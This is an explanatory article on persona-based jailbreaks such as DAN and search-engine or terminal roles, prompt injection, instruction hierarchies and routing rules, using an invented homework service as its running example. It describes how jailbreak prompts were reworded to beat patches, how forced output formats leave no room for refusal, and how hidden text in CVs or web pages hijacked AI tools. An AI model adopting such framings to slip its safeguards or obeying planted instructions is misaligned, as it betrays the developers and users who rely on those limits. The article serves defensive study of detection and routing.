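# Jailbreak prompts that assign a persona, such as a search engine, and why they can evade routing rules

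## Background: instructions, refusals, personas and routers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In one of the oldest kinds, the user asks the model to adopt a persona, such as a fictional character, an expert, a computer terminal or a search engine, and presents the real question as a request to that persona. The technique dates from the first weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some chat systems now contain several models and a router, a component that picks one of them for each request. The wording of a request can therefore affect both which model answers and what it says.

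### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. According to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, an application assembles a list of messages and labels each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. The list also includes the model's own earlier replies, labeled as assistant messages. Software then turns the list into tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as one continuous stream, with tags that mark where each role begins.

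A model's context is everything it reads before it answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant. Its context starts with the developer's instruction to be helpful and concise, followed by a user's question about a company's net income, the model's answer, and a second question about cash flow. The application also looks up documents on the company's results and adds them to the context.

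The role labels show how much authority each message has. OpenAI ranks a fixed set of root rules first, and no message can override them. System messages come next, then developer messages, user messages, and finally guidelines, which a user can override without saying so. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. A persona can legitimately change the model's behaviour within this order. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. But if a developer sets the model up as a library assistant that can print any book in full, and a reader asks for the whole text of a story about four clever bunnies, the model should still politely refuse and offer a summary. OpenAI also says that attempts to confuse the model into playing a different persona should not affect how it interprets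 higher-ranking rules.

A model follows the ranking only as far as training has taught it to. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), developers typically enforce the order through dedicated training, but a model can still give a user's request more weight than the instruction that outranks it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can guarantee that a customer's name never runs as a command, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Labels and training add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and David C doubts that anyone will ever make the separation complete.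 OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

### How models come to refuse

Models also learn to refuse through training. After its first training, on vast amounts of text, a model will continue a dangerous question about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes for ChatGPT. People judge sample answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Part of the work is teaching the model what to avoid. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) cites a Time magazine investigation that found OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic text so that ChatGPT could learn to detect and avoid it.

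This produces a tendency to refuse. In some contexts a refusal becomes the most likely continuation, but the knowledge needed to answer stays in the model. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions in February 2023, told the Post that many safeguards felt "tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities".

Because trained refusals sometimes fail, companies also put checks outside the model. A safety classifier is a smaller model that scores requests or answers for prohibited content, and the surrounding system blocks or diverts those that score too high. The classifier is trained separately and makes different mistakes, so it can miss a message that the main model then refuses, or flag one that the main model would have answered.

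### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as someone or something else, which can be a character or a tool, such as a search engine. For example, a user might ask a model to play a television quiz host and name the capital of Peru in one sentence. The bare request is the part the user wants answered, in this case the question about Peru. The rest of the prompt is the frame, which can include a role, a scene, a task and rules for the output. This example is harmless, and a persona prompt is a jailbreak only when it gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

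OpenAI's Model Spec gives a harmless example that is close to a jailbreak. A developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a pupil in an algebra class, giving hints but never the solution. The pupil then tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve a problem about the sides of a rectangular garden. OpenAI wants the model to keep coaching. If it wrote out the full solution instead, the pupil would have jailbroken the tutor and got an undeserved mark.

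In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model will read, so that it obeys someone other than its user or developer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications against a list of requirements. One candidate adds a line to their CV that human readers can't see, telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter has asked for nothing improper and may never learn why this candidate scored so well.

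Publications use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. NIST calls prompt injection "direct" when users themselves add instructions that override the developer's, and "indirect" when the instructions are in a planted document. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) defines jailbreaking as a process that employs prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the terms more clearly. It describes a jailbreak as a user instruction meant to override the system's safety instructions, and a prompt injection as tool output meant to override the user's instructions.

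The pupil in the algebra class wrote the troublesome text and wanted its result, whereas the recruiter is the victim of text that someone else wrote. A defence that looks for commands hidden in documents is designed for cases like the recruiter's, and there is no reason to assume that it will also detect cases like the pupil's.

### From terminals to "Do Anything Now"

The first persona prompts to attract wide notice were playful. On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, Willison (2022) linked to an experiment in which Jonas Degrave asked the chatbot to act as a Linux terminal, the text window in which users type commands to a computer. Degrave entered increasingly complicated commands and got surprisingly realistic results, although no computer was executing the commands. By the end, the model was inventing replies from an imagined version of itself, reached over an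 imagined internet connection. This was not a jailbreak, because Degrave was not seeking anything that ChatGPT would have refused.

The jailbreak appeared the same month and had similar origins. A 22-year-old college student, whom the Post identifies only as Walker, had been reading a Reddit forum where users showed one another how to make ChatGPT act like a computer terminal or discuss politics in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". Walker wrote a prompt that asked the model to pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona free of the usual rules. As DAN, ChatGPT answered questions it otherwise declined and speculated about who had killed President Kennedy. Walker told the paper that the aim was to see how strict the restrictions were.

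Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company declined to comment on DAN and tends not to discuss how it handles particular loopholes. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the versions like software releases. At some point, asking the model to pretend was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added an invented game with a penalty for leaving the role.

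Liu and colleagues gathered 78 jailbreak prompts, up to late April 2023, from a single website devoted to them and found that 97% relied on some form of pretending. That category includes mock research experiments as well as personas, and the prompts were not a random sample, because enthusiasts post their favourites on the site. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The platforms' users had marked 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks. One of the public datasets held 166 prompts for roles such as translator, storyteller and Linux terminal, and only two of them were jailbreaks.

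Shen and colleagues also measured the jailbreak prompts' attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. The five most effective prompts reached 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and one of the five had been online for more than 240 days. They also tested three external safeguards, which screen inputs or outputs, and the best of them lowered the success rate by only about nine percentage points. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts fell below a 10% success rate, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts restored much of their success. Reddit users already knew this cycle of patching and rewording, without having measured it. The models in these tests are long out of use, and the results don't show how well such prompts work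 on present models. By 2025, NIST's catalogue of attack techniques included role-play, with DAN as one of its examples.

### Routers reach the public

Each of those prompts went to a single model, usually one that the user had picked from a menu. That changed for ChatGPT's users in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models, some cheaper and faster, others slower and better at reasoning, with a router to choose among them. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many people took it for a single new model. A router is the component that decides which model handles a request, and a routing rule is the condition it applies. Engineers may write the rule by hand or have a program learn it from data.

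OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a fix for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". It also made economic sense, since easy questions do not need an expensive model. But some users missed the older models, others disliked losing control over which model they got, and a few suspected the company was trying to fool them. OpenAI brought back the earlier GPT-4o for paying customers and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

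Routing was not new. William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that ensembles of models go back to around 2018 and that outsiders could not rule out a router behind GPT-4. But GPT-5's launch made routing a subject of public debate and drew attention to the fact that the system interprets a single user message more than once. The stated purpose of GPT-5's router was to match effort to difficulty. A company can also use a router for caution, by sending sensitive subjects to the model it trusts most with them.

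### The homework service

The running example is an invented service of this cautious kind. A company helps secondary-school pupils with their homework, using two models. The fast model is cheap and answers most questions, from French verbs to the causes of the First World War. The careful model is slower and costs more, and the company has set it up to check figures and add the warnings that go with them.

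The company's relevant routing rule sends questions about medicine doses to the careful model. The rule is mainly meant to make errors less likely where a child may act on the answer, rather than to prevent misuse. OpenAI's Model Spec gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, in which a model understands the task but gets it wrong.

A pupil with a health-education assignment asks a model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The pupil then asks the model to act as a search engine and show the results for the same question. Only the frame has changed, while the bare request, the pupil, the account and the developer's instructions are the same. The information is harmless and printed on the leaflet in the packet, and the company wants the careful model to supply it both times.

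## The parts of a persona prompt and what a search-engine role adds

The pupil's second message to the homework service asks a model to act as a search engine and show the results for a question about paracetamol. A fuller version of that message could have five parts. The role is the search engine. The scene is an imagined situation, such as a pupil at a library computer who has just typed a query. The task is to show the results page. The output rules set the page's format, such as a title, a web address and two lines of text for each result. The bare request is for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

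The role replaces the model's trained identity as a helpful assistant with that of a search engine, and the model has to infer how a search engine behaves from its training data. The scene adds facts that the model should treat as true during the exchange. The task defines a finished answer, here a page of results instead of an explanation. Output rules restrict the answer's form, including its length, layout and anything it should leave out. The bare request specifies the information the pupil wants, and most of the harm an answer could do depends on what that information is.

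Few prompts spell out all five parts. The pupil's actual message has no scene and no explicit output rules, because anyone who knows what a search engine is also knows what its results look like. A role can imply other parts of a prompt, which makes it hard to tell which part produced an effect.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide jailbreak prompts more coarsely in *GUARD*, a method for testing whether models comply with government guidelines. They write a prompt as P = S ⊕ Q, where S is a scenario, Q is a question, and ⊕ means that one piece of text follows the other. S corresponds to the frame and Q to the bare request. The formula fits the prompts that people shared online, which often had a gap for each user's question, better than it fits the pupil's message. Because a search engine takes queries, the pupil may shorten a full question to "paracetamol maximum daily dose". The frame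 then changes the wording of the request as well as the text around it, although the pupil still wants the same information.

### Three ways of sorting personas

Jin and colleagues also broke persona prompts into parts. They downloaded 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreak prompts, and grouped the most common words into eight characteristics: the role's name and introduction, its capabilities, examples of those capabilities, the handling of information, the denial of limitations, the response format, an obligation to produce an answer, and reminders to use if the model drops the role. Not every prompt had all eight. Liu and colleagues had also taken 78 prompts from a single website, so the two collections probably overlap.

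Five of the eight describe the role, and none is specifically for the scene. This reflects the kind of prompt that enthusiasts collected. Unlike a search engine, which a prompt can name without explaining, DAN was an invented character, so its users had to explain who DAN was and what DAN could do, and repeat the explanation when the model drifted back to its usual manner.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreak techniques by how they get past a model's safeguards. Their impersonation family has three main members: role play, fictional framing, and benign context framing, which presents a request as something like academic research. They developed the taxonomy partly from a classroom exercise at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English.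 The students produced 1,364 conversations and used impersonation in 696 of them, more than any other family.

Of those 696 attempts, 105 (15.1%) succeeded, compared with 7 of the 110 (6.4%) in which students simply asked. The students chose their own methods and usually combined several, so the difference does not measure the effect of impersonation. It also comes from one small model. For functional personas, the definitions matter more than the rates. Giarrusso and colleagues define role play as acting like "specific individuals", and their examples are a criminal, a malicious expert and an unfiltered AI. When students combined role play with other techniques, they used a fictional AI in 240 of 331 cases. These are all characters, and the definition does not obviously cover a terminal or a search engine.

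A more recent taxonomy, PIAtlas, can accommodate tools. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, built it for prompt injection, in a broad sense that includes users who override an application's instructions. Some of its personas come from jailbreak research. They start from a fixed request and ask what else in the text an attacker could change. In their account, a model makes six decisions about an instruction, and each depends on a different feature of the text: what it tells the model to do, who seems to have sent it, how easily a filter can read it, why the model should obey, what situation the model is supposed to be in, and what form the answer must take. Each feature defines one class of attack. They describe the six decisions as a simplified model of behaviour and do not assume that a network contains six matching components.

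Personas belong to scenario framing, a class of techniques that change the situation. The class has four techniques: persona, simulation, fiction and hypotheticals, and game or challenge. The persona technique has six listed forms: an AI without rules, a special operating mode, a villain, a split self, a personality trait and a job. A job persona gives the model "a functional role or profession" in place of its own, such as a mail-forwarding agent. In simulation, the model emulates another system and presents its output as that system's behaviour. The listed forms are a terminal or interpreter and a sandbox in which actions supposedly have no consequences.

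A search engine fits both techniques because it has a function and is also another system, though neither list mentions one. The labelling rules allow two labels when two entries at the same level fit equally well, so an annotator could reasonably assign both. The job persona also includes both a pharmacist and a mail-forwarding program, although a model would have to imitate them in quite different ways.

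The five parts of a persona prompt correspond only roughly to the two more detailed schemes:

| Part of the prompt | Nearest characteristics in Jin and colleagues | Nearest class in Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Name, capabilities, examples, denial of limitations, reminders | Scenario framing (persona or simulation) |
| Scene | None of its own | Scenario framing (simulation, fiction or game) |
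| Task | Obligation to produce an answer | Instruction manipulation |
| Output rules | Response format, handling of information | Output coercion |
| Bare request | Outside the scheme, as the question | Outside the scheme, as the request |

Both schemes leave out the bare request, so they can be used to compare frames regardless of the question. PIAtlas also separates the role from the output rules, which a search-engine prompt usually combines.

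To count how often each class occurs, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. It labelled 13.6% of them as using scenario framing. The share was 4.3% in 4,000 templates from a competition in which people attacked an email assistant with live defences. That may mean that framing is less useful against a defended system, or only that attackers have little reason to use a story against an email assistant. Damianakis also labelled 300 templates from the two sets by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed about scenario framing in 99% of cases. The counts don't show how often search-engine roles occur, because the taxonomy has no label for them.

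### Characters and tools

Suppose the pupil asks the model to play a retired ship's doctor instead of a search engine. The doctor has a past, opinions, a way of talking and presumably some concern for the patient. To play the part, the model has to guess what such a person would want to say as well as what they would know. The doctor might tell a story about a storm at sea, scold the pupil about taking pills on an empty stomach, or decline to name a dose before hearing who is ill.

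A villain persona is built in the same way, but with worse motives. People choose a villain for a jailbreak because the character would be willing to answer. Many of the prompts that Jin and colleagues analysed also state explicitly which limits the character lacks.

A functional persona, such as a search engine, takes an input and returns a familiar kind of output. The model only has to imitate that output, with hardly any voice and no motives to portray. The prompt need not mention rules, refusals or freedom, and many harmless prompts have the same form. In the taxonomies' terms, DAN and a search engine both change the situation in which the model judges a request, but only DAN replaces the assistant with a speaker who wants to answer.

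The boundary between a character and a tool is not always clear. An "expert pharmacist" can be a character with a bedside manner, or little more than a label for accurate answers about medicines. Degrave's terminal began as a tool and ended up displaying the replies of an imagined chatbot. How much a model treats a role as a person rather than a tool probably depends on the rest of the prompt.

### What the search-engine role may change

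No published study appears to isolate the effect of the search-engine persona by putting the same questions to the same model with and without the role, keeping the rest of the prompt constant. The role might matter for four plausible reasons, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A search-engine role changes the task from answering a question to simulating a program's output. Damianakis and Psounis's definition of simulation covers this kind of prompt, and an early experiment by Degrave showed that a chat model can keep up such a pretence for a long time. The claim that a model will therefore reveal more than it otherwise would is an inference. It rests on the idea that a model may treat "what would this program display?" as a question about the program and give less weight to what the display contains. But a well-trained model could just as well ignore the pretence and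 assess the text it is about to produce.

A search-engine role also means the model no longer speaks as an adviser. The homework company's careful model adds warnings to medicine doses, and a good adviser might ask the pupil's age or mention other products that contain paracetamol. People do not expect that from a list of links. Damianakis and Psounis offer a theoretical reason to think this matters, which is that training ties a model's safety behaviour to the assistant's situation, so a new situation may weaken it. They use this idea to derive their classes but do not test it on a search engine, so it is also an inference that the role makes a model less careful. OpenAI's Model Spec is meant to prevent this, at least when higher-ranking rules apply.

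Asking for search results also suggests that the answer is already public, because a search engine lists pages that other people have published. The model might then treat answering as pointing to information rather than disclosing it. None of the three taxonomies has an entry for this presumption. The closest is PIAtlas's entry for false premises, which are untrue claims about the world that make an attacker's step look correct, but the pupil makes no claim, and the implication comes from the role itself. The paracetamol dose is in fact public, since it is on the leaflet. For other requests, the presumption could be false, or true only of scattered facts that nobody had put together before the model did.

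The search-results format has no obvious place for a refusal. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributes some failures of safety training to competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The paper hypothesises that models comply with harmless-looking instructions about an answer's form because training penalised them for refusing harmless instructions. Damianakis and Psounis include forced formats in their list of techniques and say they leave no room for a refusal. Both works support the general mechanism, but neither tests it on a page of search results.

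Even if the format has this effect, the effect may have little to do with the search-engine role. Anyone can ask for a title, an address and two lines of text without mentioning a search engine. Damianakis and Psounis classified forced formats as output coercion, separate from scenario framing, and found the two classes together in only 75 of the 4,663 benchmark templates. The format is also less restrictive than it looks, because a real search engine can return no results or put a warning above them, and a model playing one can do the same.

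A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle whether machine-like frames work less well than characters. They sorted prompts into ten patterns and measured how often each succeeded against ChatGPT. Prompts that asked the model to simulate jailbreaking succeeded 93.5% of the time, and those that invoked a superior model 93.3%. Program-execution prompts came last with 69.0%. However, the prompts differed in much more than their role, and a request to run a program is not necessarily a functional persona. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted a later scheme with a category of the same name, they classed program execution as instructions written as code, a kind of obfuscation, rather than as simulation.

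Separating the four effects would require several versions of one harmless prompt. A researcher could ask a model for the paracetamol dose plainly, ask for it in the layout of search results, assign the search-engine role but ask for ordinary prose, and combine the role with the layout. If the two versions with the role produced at least as many warnings as the two without it, the role would have added nothing on that question.

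Jin and colleagues judge framed answers by how little they resemble a refusal, assuming that a very different answer is more likely to break the guidelines. A results page looks nothing like a refusal even if every entry on it is useless, so a study of this persona would also have to check what the results contain.

### Simulated search and real search

Asking a model to act as a search engine does not make it search the web. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, includes a card titled "ChatGPT is not a database". According to the card, a model picks up knowledge from its training texts but does not keep the texts themselves, and it cannot look anything up. An application can make lookups possible by connecting the model to a browser, but what the browser finds may differ from what the model would have written on its own.

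In a simulated search, the model writes the results in the same way as any other answer, so the pages it lists need not exist. *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses a model this way, in place of search engines and other tools. Its instructions call for "realistic search results with authentic-looking URLs" and believable titles, extracts and domains. They also suggest which kinds of address suit which source, such as university domains for educational material, and require proper citation details for academic searches.

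A pupil who copies such a result into an assignment may therefore cite a page that nobody wrote. The dose could still be correct even if the address is invented, because the figure probably appeared many times in the model's training data. But the layout makes the figure look as though someone could check it. Simulated search results from a jailbreak are likewise no more reliable than the model's other answers, and a published source in the list may be invented.

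In a real search, by contrast, the application sends a query to a search service and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's context, which makes prompt injection possible. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

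Their list of disclosed incidents includes two in which text on a web page hijacked an AI browser. In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave reported that an instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit could take over Perplexity's Comet browser. In October, the security firm Cyberhaven reported visible text on a web page instructing OpenAI's Atlas browser to navigate elsewhere. In both cases, a plain instruction was enough once the browser had loaded the page, and the text didn't need to assign a persona.

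PIAtlas also lists a technique that is easy to confuse with a search-engine role. An attacker can write text that imitates a search tool's output, so that the model mistakes it for something the application retrieved. This fakes the source of the text, and PIAtlas classifies it as structural spoofing. The pupil, by contrast, openly asks the model to pretend, without disguising where the text comes from.

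In chat applications with a real search tool, a request to act as a search engine is ambiguous. The model may call the tool or make up the results, and the two pages can look alike. The application's record of tool calls shows which happened. If the model called no tool, there is no retrieved page for an injection detector to scan, and the only unusual text in the context is the pupil's message.

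## Everyday prompts that have the same form

Programmers, teachers, novelists and people preparing for job interviews commonly write prompts that assign a model a role, mostly to get things that no model would refuse. A system that treated the search engine role in the pupil's prompt as a warning sign would have to flag all these prompts too.

### Roles in ordinary use

Many applications give the model a role before the user types anything, through developer instructions that begin with "You are" and name a job, such as the maths tutor in OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts that programmers had built into software and published on GitHub. They split each message into separate instructions and sorted these into 42 kinds, including specifying a role. Among the prompts with an identifiable subject, education was the most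 common, and creative writing and human resources were also in the top ten.

Jailbreak researchers also assign personas in their prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, used a model to separate each jailbreak's reusable template from the request inside it. The model's instructions included the words "You are a security analyst".

Users assign roles for much the same reasons as developers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of asking for feedback from a professor or an analysis from an experienced security engineer. Other users want to rehearse something. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, one of the topics given to participants was to practise a difficult conversation with the chatbot playing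 a colleague who keeps missing deadlines. Users can also practise for an interview by having the model ask what an employer might ask, so that a bad answer doesn't hurt their chances of getting the job.

In fictional role-play, the persona is the purpose of the prompt. Users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, write descriptions of characters and then talk to them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined 2,468 of these descriptions, along with posts on Reddit, and identified two main uses: romantic or intimate role-play, and exploring stories in fictional settings. A rule that flagged personas would flag nearly every conversation on a service like this.

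These studies show that roles are common in particular settings, but not what share of all requests assigns one. Basmov and colleagues left out chat conversations, Ji and colleagues selected conversations because they contained a role, and Character.AI is designed for role-play.

### The terminal prompt in two kinds of collection

Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection of prompts, dates from 5 December 2022, the day Willison linked to Degrave's terminal experiment. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, it had 123,927 GitHub stars (which work as bookmarks) by May 2025. Shen and colleagues took their 166 mostly harmless role prompts from this collection, including the Linux terminal prompt.

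Deutsche Telekom's *10 Useful ChatGPT Prompts For Developers* recommends a terminal prompt for learning and checking commands without risking damage to one's own system. But *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on jailbreaking robots, lists the terminal prompt among its collected jailbreak prompts. It may have been included because some of the examples were scraped automatically from prompt-sharing sites, where harmless and harmful prompts appear side by side.

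Deutsche Telekom's recommended version also tells the model to reply with only the terminal's output. A programmer has a good reason to want this, because a real terminal doesn't add commentary. Someone trying to keep a warning out of the answer could use the same rule, and a reader couldn't tell the two users apart from its wording.

### A model that plays Google

The closest harmless match to the pupil's request comes from research on training models. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach a language model to query a search engine, read the results, and then either search again or answer. Such training can take hundreds of thousands of searches, which cost money and return results of unpredictable quality. So they had a second language model play the search engine. In its prompt, they first told it that it was Google, then asked for five documents of about 30 words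 each in response to a query.

During training, the first model receives a question, reasons about it and writes a query. The second model, the simulator, writes the five documents, which go into the first model's context. After one or more rounds, the first model answers, and a formula scores the answer by how many words it shares with the correct one. Training then makes the first model's high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simulator stays the same.

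Sun and colleagues could also control how good the results were. They first trained the simulator on examples of helpful and unhelpful documents from a real search engine, so that changing a keyword in its prompt from "useful" to "noisy" made its results worse. The prompt also contained the original question and its correct answer. The chance of noisy results rose during training according to this formula:

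p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

Here p_i is the probability of noisy results at step i out of m, p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and the end, and b is normally 4. With that value, b^(i/m) equals 2 halfway through, so the probability has completed only a third of its rise. The first model therefore learns the routine mostly on decent results and is trained on the worst ones late.

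In the final test, the trained models used the real Google on seven sets of questions. A small model averaged 34.5% correct answers after training with the largest simulator and 32.8% after training with Google. It averaged 31.5% when Sun and colleagues gave a simulator of the same size only the prompt, without the preparatory training. The small model had scored 8.8% before this training. The gaps between the three trained versions are too small to support firm conclusions, but they suggest that a model given only a search-engine role can stand in for a search engine fairly well, at least for this purpose.

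The frame is very similar to the pupil's. It has a functional persona, a task and output rules around a query, and the documents are fictional. The purpose is different, but a rule based only on the persona could not detect that.

### What an expert role does to an answer

Many people assign an expert role because they expect a more accurate answer. Recent tests have found little evidence that this improves accuracy, although roles do change answers in other ways.

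*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with answers that a program could check. Telling a model to act as an expert helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Adding an irrelevant detail to the persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower a score by almost 30 percentage points.

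Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found worse results with expert roles in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, they asked a model for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a maths expert. The two studies used different models and wording, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

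Open-ended questions are a better test of what users gain. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 of them to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and had another model mark the answers out of five. Giving the model a generic expert role left accuracy at 4.05, raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.82, and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The role helped most when people wanted advice, especially on medicine and psychology, and tended to make answers worse when they wanted a concept explained.

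Ji and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, on tasks from real chat logs, with and without the role that the user had assigned. With the role, six of the models gave answers with clearly more expert depth, but all eight got worse at following strict instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. The share of answers that met every such instruction fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, including a drop from 78% to 58% for GPT-5.4. Ji and colleagues tested only rules about form and wording, not whether a role also makes a model less likely to follow its safety rules.

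Some roles make a model more careful. When Hu and colleagues assigned the role of a safety monitor, the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of test attacks, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. The effect depended on the model's training. Two of the six models, which had lost their safety training when developers retrained them for reasoning, refused none of the attacks with or without the role. So detecting a role in a prompt isn't enough to predict whether the model will be more or less cautious.

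### Jailbreak prompts beside ordinary ones

Jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection from 2023 averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and they grew longer over the year. But length is a poor guide to whether any single prompt is a jailbreak, because a careful developer's instructions can run to several pages and the pupil's message is one sentence.

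Shen and colleagues also compared the prompts by meaning. They used a program to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then reduced each list to a point on a flat map. Most of the jailbreaks landed near a group of ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. The researchers read that group and found that many of its prompts asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character. They concluded that a detector based on meaning would have trouble telling the jailbreaks from these ordinary prompts. But reducing 384 numbers to two discards a lot of information, and a detector that used the rest might do better.

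Human readers had much less trouble. Three people labelled a random sample of 200 ordinary prompts and 200 jailbreaks and agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement. Presumably they looked at each prompt's purpose, which isn't clear from the games and characters that both kinds have in common.

Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that 97% of the jailbreaks they collected used pretending. Their data can't be used to estimate what share of pretending prompts are jailbreaks, because they collected only jailbreaks. In a collection that Shen and colleagues studied the same year, 9% of prompts were jailbreaks, but this isn't a good estimate for ordinary traffic because their sources included forums devoted to jailbreaking.

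### Why a role is weak evidence of intent

Suppose a service flags every request that assigns a persona. It receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Personas appear in 60% of the harmful requests and 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Persona (flagged) | No persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
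| Total | 50,055 | 949,945 | 1,000,000 |

The rule catches 60 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 49,995 harmless ones (false positives). Only 60 of its 50,055 flags, or about 0.12%, are correct.

In this example, a persona is twelve times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, so it is evidence that a request is harmful. Seeing one should raise the service's estimate of that chance from 0.01% to about 0.12%. The chance is still small because harmful requests are so rare to begin with. There are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one overall, and about 833 for every harmful one among requests with personas.

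Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly help. If all 100 used a persona, the share of correct flags would rise only to 0.2%, because almost all the flags come from the 5% of harmless requests that use one. For half the flags to be right when 60 harmful requests are caught, only 60 of the 999,900 harmless requests could use a persona. That is unrealistic, given how many people use roles for tutoring, fiction and programming.

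The result depends more on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million were harmful and the other percentages stayed the same, about 11% of the flags would be right. A chatbot popular with jailbreak enthusiasts might get that proportion of harmful requests, though a homework service probably wouldn't.

A role can still be useful alongside stronger evidence. Suppose the request without the role raises the chance that the user means harm from one in 10,000 to one in two. The role could not have done that alone, but if it is independent of that evidence and still twelve times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, it raises the chance further, to about 92%. In the pupil's case, the request is for a figure on a medicine leaflet, and the search engine role adds very little reason for suspicion.

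The effect of the false positives depends on what a flag does. If the homework company only sent flagged questions to its careful model, the 49,995 mistakes would cost it some money and make some pupils wait. If it blocked them, it would turn away 49,995 harmless questions to stop 60 harmful ones.

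## How routing rules decide which model answers

To send dose questions to its careful model, the homework company needs a program that recognises them. The simplest kind checks each message against a list of words. If the message contains "dose", "dosage" or the name of a common medicine, the careful model answers. An engineer can write this rule in an afternoon and anyone can read it, but it misses a pupil's question about how many tablets are too many unless the list includes "tablets".

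A learned rule starts from examples. The company collects a few thousand past questions, people mark the ones about doses, and a small model learns to reproduce their labels. For each new request x, it gives a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The company chooses a threshold t, and the router applies one condition:

if s(x) ≥ t, send x to the careful model; otherwise, send it to the fast model.

The word list fits the same form, with s(x) equal to 1 when a listed word appears and 0 when none does.

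Suppose the pupil's paracetamol question scores 0.83, a question about the history of aspirin 0.34 and one about French verbs 0.01. With the threshold t at 0.5, only the paracetamol question goes to the careful model. With t at 0.3, the aspirin question goes there too. Lowering the threshold sends more dose questions to the careful model, but also more questions that aren't about doses.

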